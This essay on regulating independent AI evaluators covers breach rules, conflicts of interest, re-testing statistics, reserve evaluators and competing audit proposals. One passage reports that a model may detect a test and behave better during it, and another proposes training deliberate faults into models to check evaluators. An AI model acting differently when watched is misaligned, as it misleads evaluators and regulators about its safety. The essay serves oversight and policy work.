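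A simple rule that revokes an evaluator's recognition after a security breach could go wrong, as METR's experience shows. In March 2026 attackers stole a digital key that gave METR access to public AI models. They used $600,000 worth of credits in the weeks before anyone noticed (Woollacott, 2026, *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*). In May attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point METR had accidentally left exposed. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either incident.

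If the law had required suspension after any breach, officials might have interrupted METR's assessment of four developers because of a stolen key to models that were already public. Evaluators would also have had a reason to hide breaches, whereas METR published an account of its own breach. But the weeks of delay would matter greatly if someone stole access to an unreleased model. A more sensible rule would automatically cut off an evaluator's access to sensitive models when there is evidence that an intruder has reached them, or when the evaluator fails to report a breach on time. Officials could then decide whether the evaluator should lose its recognition.

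Some conflicts of interest also suit an automatic rule. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A law could require an evaluator to stop assessing a developer as soon as the two begin acquisition talks, without requiring proof that the talks affected its work.

Friendships and former jobs are harder to regulate in this way. Gyges notes that METR has worked from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. But expertise in advanced AI is scarce, and banning all such ties could exclude many of the people who know how to test it. Requiring individuals to disclose their ties and stay out of particular assessments would exclude fewer of them. OpenAI's programme includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off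 periods.

Deciding whether to revoke recognition takes the most judgement when an evaluator has reached a mistaken conclusion. METR and Anthropic disagreed about the July models even though METR had seen a private version of the company's risk report and extensive internal data. If evaluators automatically lost recognition whenever a conclusion proved wrong, they would have a strong incentive to repeat one another's findings or fail every model. An incident involving an approved model should instead trigger an investigation with a fixed deadline. The deadline would make it harder for officials to postpone a difficult decision, and the investigation would leave the result open.

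### How many re-tests would reveal a bad evaluator?

A regulator could check an evaluator by re-testing a random selection of the models it had passed. Suppose that 10% of those models should have failed, and that re-tests are always accurate. The chance that one re-test finds nothing wrong is 0.9, and the chance that five all find nothing wrong is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 0.59, so five re-tests have only a 41% chance of revealing an error. For a 95% chance, the regulator needs at least 29 re-tests, because 29 is the smallest *n* for which 0.9<sup>*n*</sup> is no more than 0.05.

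| Passed models that should have failed | Chance that five re-tests reveal an error | Re-tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 83% | 9 |
| 10% | 41% | 29 |
| 5% | 23% | 59 |
| 1% | 5% | 299 |

If an evaluator passed six models a year, a regulator that re-tested every one would need almost five years to complete 29 re-tests. The evaluator's staff and methods might have changed completely by then.

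If a regulator re-tests five models that an evaluator has passed and finds one error, the evaluator's true error rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 72%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If all five models pass again, the regulator still cannot rule out an error rate of 45%. Five re-tests are therefore too few to measure how often an evaluator is wrong, though a regulator could justify removing one for a single grossly negligent assessment.

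These calculations are also too optimistic. If re-tests catch only half of the errors, an evaluator with a 10% error rate will look like one with a 5% rate, and the regulator will need 59 re-tests. The calculations also treat each model as independent evidence, although a developer's successive models are often similar and an evaluator may use the same flawed test on all of them. Errors would then come in clusters, so most re-tests might add little information, but one well-chosen re-test could expose a fault in many assessments.

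A model may also detect a test and behave differently. Apollo Research reports that its earlier work with OpenAI demonstrated this effect. A model that behaved better during tests could mislead both the evaluator and the re-tester, and their agreement would wrongly reassure the regulator.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this as one of three reasons why testing a finished model is inadequate. The others are that a model may do serious harm inside the company long before its release, and that safety often depends on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model. Re-testing the released model would not show whether an evaluator had overlooked a gap in that monitoring.

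### What counts as a wrong pass?

Re-testing also requires an agreed pass mark. Cotra, a METR staff member writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that none yet exists for the risk that humans lose control of AI, because scientists have no settled way to measure that risk and developers' claims about it are too imprecise to verify or disprove. If so, two evaluators could reach opposite conclusions without either making an identifiable mistake, and a regulator could not count wrong passes.

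A state could partly address this by beginning with narrower claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators confirm or refute developers' specific safety claims. A developer might claim that its monitoring covers every AI agent working inside the company. An evaluator could search for unmonitored agents, and a regulator could later check whether the evaluator had missed any. This would give the regulator a definite result to compare, though it would not establish that the company was safe overall.

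Cotra proposes that evaluators publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can form their own views and identify evaluators that were careless or too friendly to developers. Anthropic's redactions show the limits of this approach, and some of the redacted information could help competitors or malicious users. A state could avoid much of this problem by giving its regulator a legal right to read the unredacted reports in confidence. Transluce's complete findings are currently due to go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, not to a public authority.

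The regulator could also collect evidence without waiting for new models:

- It could repeat a random sample of the individual test runs behind one assessment. Dozens of runs might be available from a single model, as well as records of what the model did. Repeating them would expose invented or careless results, much as back-checks did with Gujarat's pollution auditors, but it would not reveal that the evaluator had chosen the wrong tests.
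- It could give several evaluators the same model, after researchers had deliberately trained a fault into it, and see who found the fault. The regulator would know the right answer and could run many trials a year. An artificial fault might be easier to find than a natural one, so a good score would not guarantee good work on real models.
- It could assign two evaluators to the same model at random and investigate where they disagree. Both would judge the same model, unlike the FAA and Boeing in their alternate weeks.

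All of these depend on methods that another team can repeat. Discussing METR's access to Anthropic, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

### Who could take over?

A second evaluator is useful in an emergency only if it already has access. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who works on its premises, and it can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A replacement would have to go through similar checks, learn the company's systems and agree on terms before testing anything. A state could require each large developer to keep a reserve evaluator with a signed contract and approved staff.

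Developers would not have to pay for the same work twice if the reserve evaluator carried out, say, one assessment in four. That would keep its knowledge current and give the regulator results to compare with the main evaluator's. The state should choose the reserve, or at least be able to reject the developer's choice, because a developer might pick a firm it expects to be lenient. The reserve also needs some tests of its own. If both evaluators use the same software and questions, the handover will be quicker, but the reserve may repeat the main evaluator's mistakes.

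Public testers could test for the most dangerous capabilities while a private replacement tested for the rest. The public testers would need the same advance preparation as the replacement, including a legal right of access even if the developer objected. A public body that had never worked with a company's models could not do much in a week, however many experts it employed.

The state also needs a default rule on whether releases can continue until someone completes a new assessment. If releases continue, a developer facing a strict evaluator could benefit from having it removed shortly before a launch. If releases stop, a competitor could delay a launch by making a false complaint, and officials might be afraid to act against a widely used evaluator. Financial guarantees like those the EPA required from fuel auditors would not solve this, because paying compensation does not replace a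 dangerous release with a safe one.

### A removal one week before a release

Suppose a state requires an independent assessment before release, and three developers all use the same evaluator. The state then revokes the evaluator's recognition after finding that it reported tests nobody had run.

Ash plans to launch a hosted model the following Monday. Users will reach it through Ash's servers and will not receive a copy. Birch plans to publish a downloadable model on the same day. Cedar launched a hosted model six months ago, after the evaluator approved it.

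Fully replacing all three assessments within the week is unrealistic. METR's work at Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks. Three assessments of that size would take about 83 person-weeks, or roughly eight weeks for a team of ten. This figure is only a guide, since METR was studying the pace of research, not approving a model. But Apollo's pilot at OpenAI is larger still, with six people for four months.

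As a more limited response, the state could secure the evaluator's records and identify which tests were false. A reserve evaluator or public team could then spend the week repeating the tests for the most serious dangers. METR's inquiry at OpenAI suggests that three people can learn a good deal in six days, though they had a defined incident to investigate, extensive help from OpenAI and $400,000 of computing. They also had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

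If those tests found no serious problem, the state could let Ash open its model to a limited number of users, monitor their use closely, and complete the full assessment over the next two months. If the assessment went badly, Ash could disable a feature or withdraw the model. This would stop further use but not undo harm that had already occurred. Delaying the launch would not stop Ash's own staff from using the model, so the state would need a separate rule if the main danger came from internal use.

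Birch should wait for the new assessment before releasing its model. An unnecessary delay would last a few months, but Birch cannot recall copies of the model once people have downloaded them. Users can also retrain those copies to remove safeguards, so the assessment has to examine what a hostile user could turn the model into. Few outside organisations can run that kind of test.

Birch would have a reasonable objection, since it did nothing wrong and its competitors could keep working. The delay might also achieve little if people could already download an equally capable model. The state could allow an exception where Birch shows this, but a reviewer would have to test the comparison rather than accept Birch's description of it. Without an exception, the rule could stop harmless releases because too few evaluators were available.

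Cedar could keep its model available while the reserve evaluator repeated the missing tests by a fixed date. The FAA similarly let pilots keep their certificates while it retested them. The state should shorten the period or restrict some uses of the model if the false results concerned a severe danger. If Cedar's model had been downloadable, a failed re-test could still have helped the state warn the public and prepare defences, but the state could not have taken the model out of use.

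The result would also differ if the evaluator had lost recognition for a reason unrelated to its work. For example, if the state had withdrawn recognition because a foreign government had just bought the evaluator, there would be little reason to doubt assessments completed before the sale. Ash and Birch could release their models on schedule, and only new assessments would need another evaluator.

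### Three proposals for dividing the work

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argue for licensed private regulators in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Governments often lack the expertise to write detailed rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves do not answer to the public. They propose that the government decide what outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to buy services from these regulators, which would compete to find better and cheaper methods. The government would check the results and could revoke licences.

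This proposal improves on a voluntary system because developers could not opt out of supervision altogether and competition would create alternatives to an evaluator that lost its licence. But it relies on the government to notice when a private regulator is achieving poor outcomes, and the re-testing figures show that evidence of this would accumulate slowly. Catastrophes are too rare to be used to measure a regulator's performance, and developers may prefer a lenient regulator long before officials can show that it is lenient.

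*Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), by Merlin Stein and co-authors, compares nine systems of auditing in other industries. It recommends that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests that need deep access to a model, because the risks are high, the information is sensitive and developers' claims are expensive to verify. Private auditors, supervised by public bodies, could examine security and company management and run tests that need only ordinary access to the model.

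Under this arrangement, a state could remove a private auditor without losing its ability to check for the worst dangers. Public testers also do not depend on developers for repeat business. The main objection is cost. Stein and co-authors think that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of staff, and a government would have to compete for them with some of the richest companies in the world. Public ownership also would not remove political pressure, as the Education Department's reversals over ACICS showed.

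*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) argues for private audits much more thorough than most current testing. Publishing more information cannot replace these audits, because some of the relevant facts are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Auditors would use secure access to those facts to verify developers' claims and judge their practices against standards. The proposal has four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks designed to withstand deception by the developer.

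The levels would help a regulator describe how much an audit had established. An evaluator that could no longer support the highest level might keep its recognition for less demanding work, which would disrupt its clients less than losing recognition entirely. The levels would not by themselves give evaluators the access they need or provide a replacement evaluator. If only one firm could work at the highest level, the state would still have to choose between keeping a firm it distrusted and doing without its tests.

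The proposals can be combined. Private evaluators could compete to assess company practices and the less dangerous capabilities, while a public team tested for irreversible harms. The state would have to fund that team before it was needed and let it routinely test models alongside private evaluators, so that the team had practice before it had to replace one.
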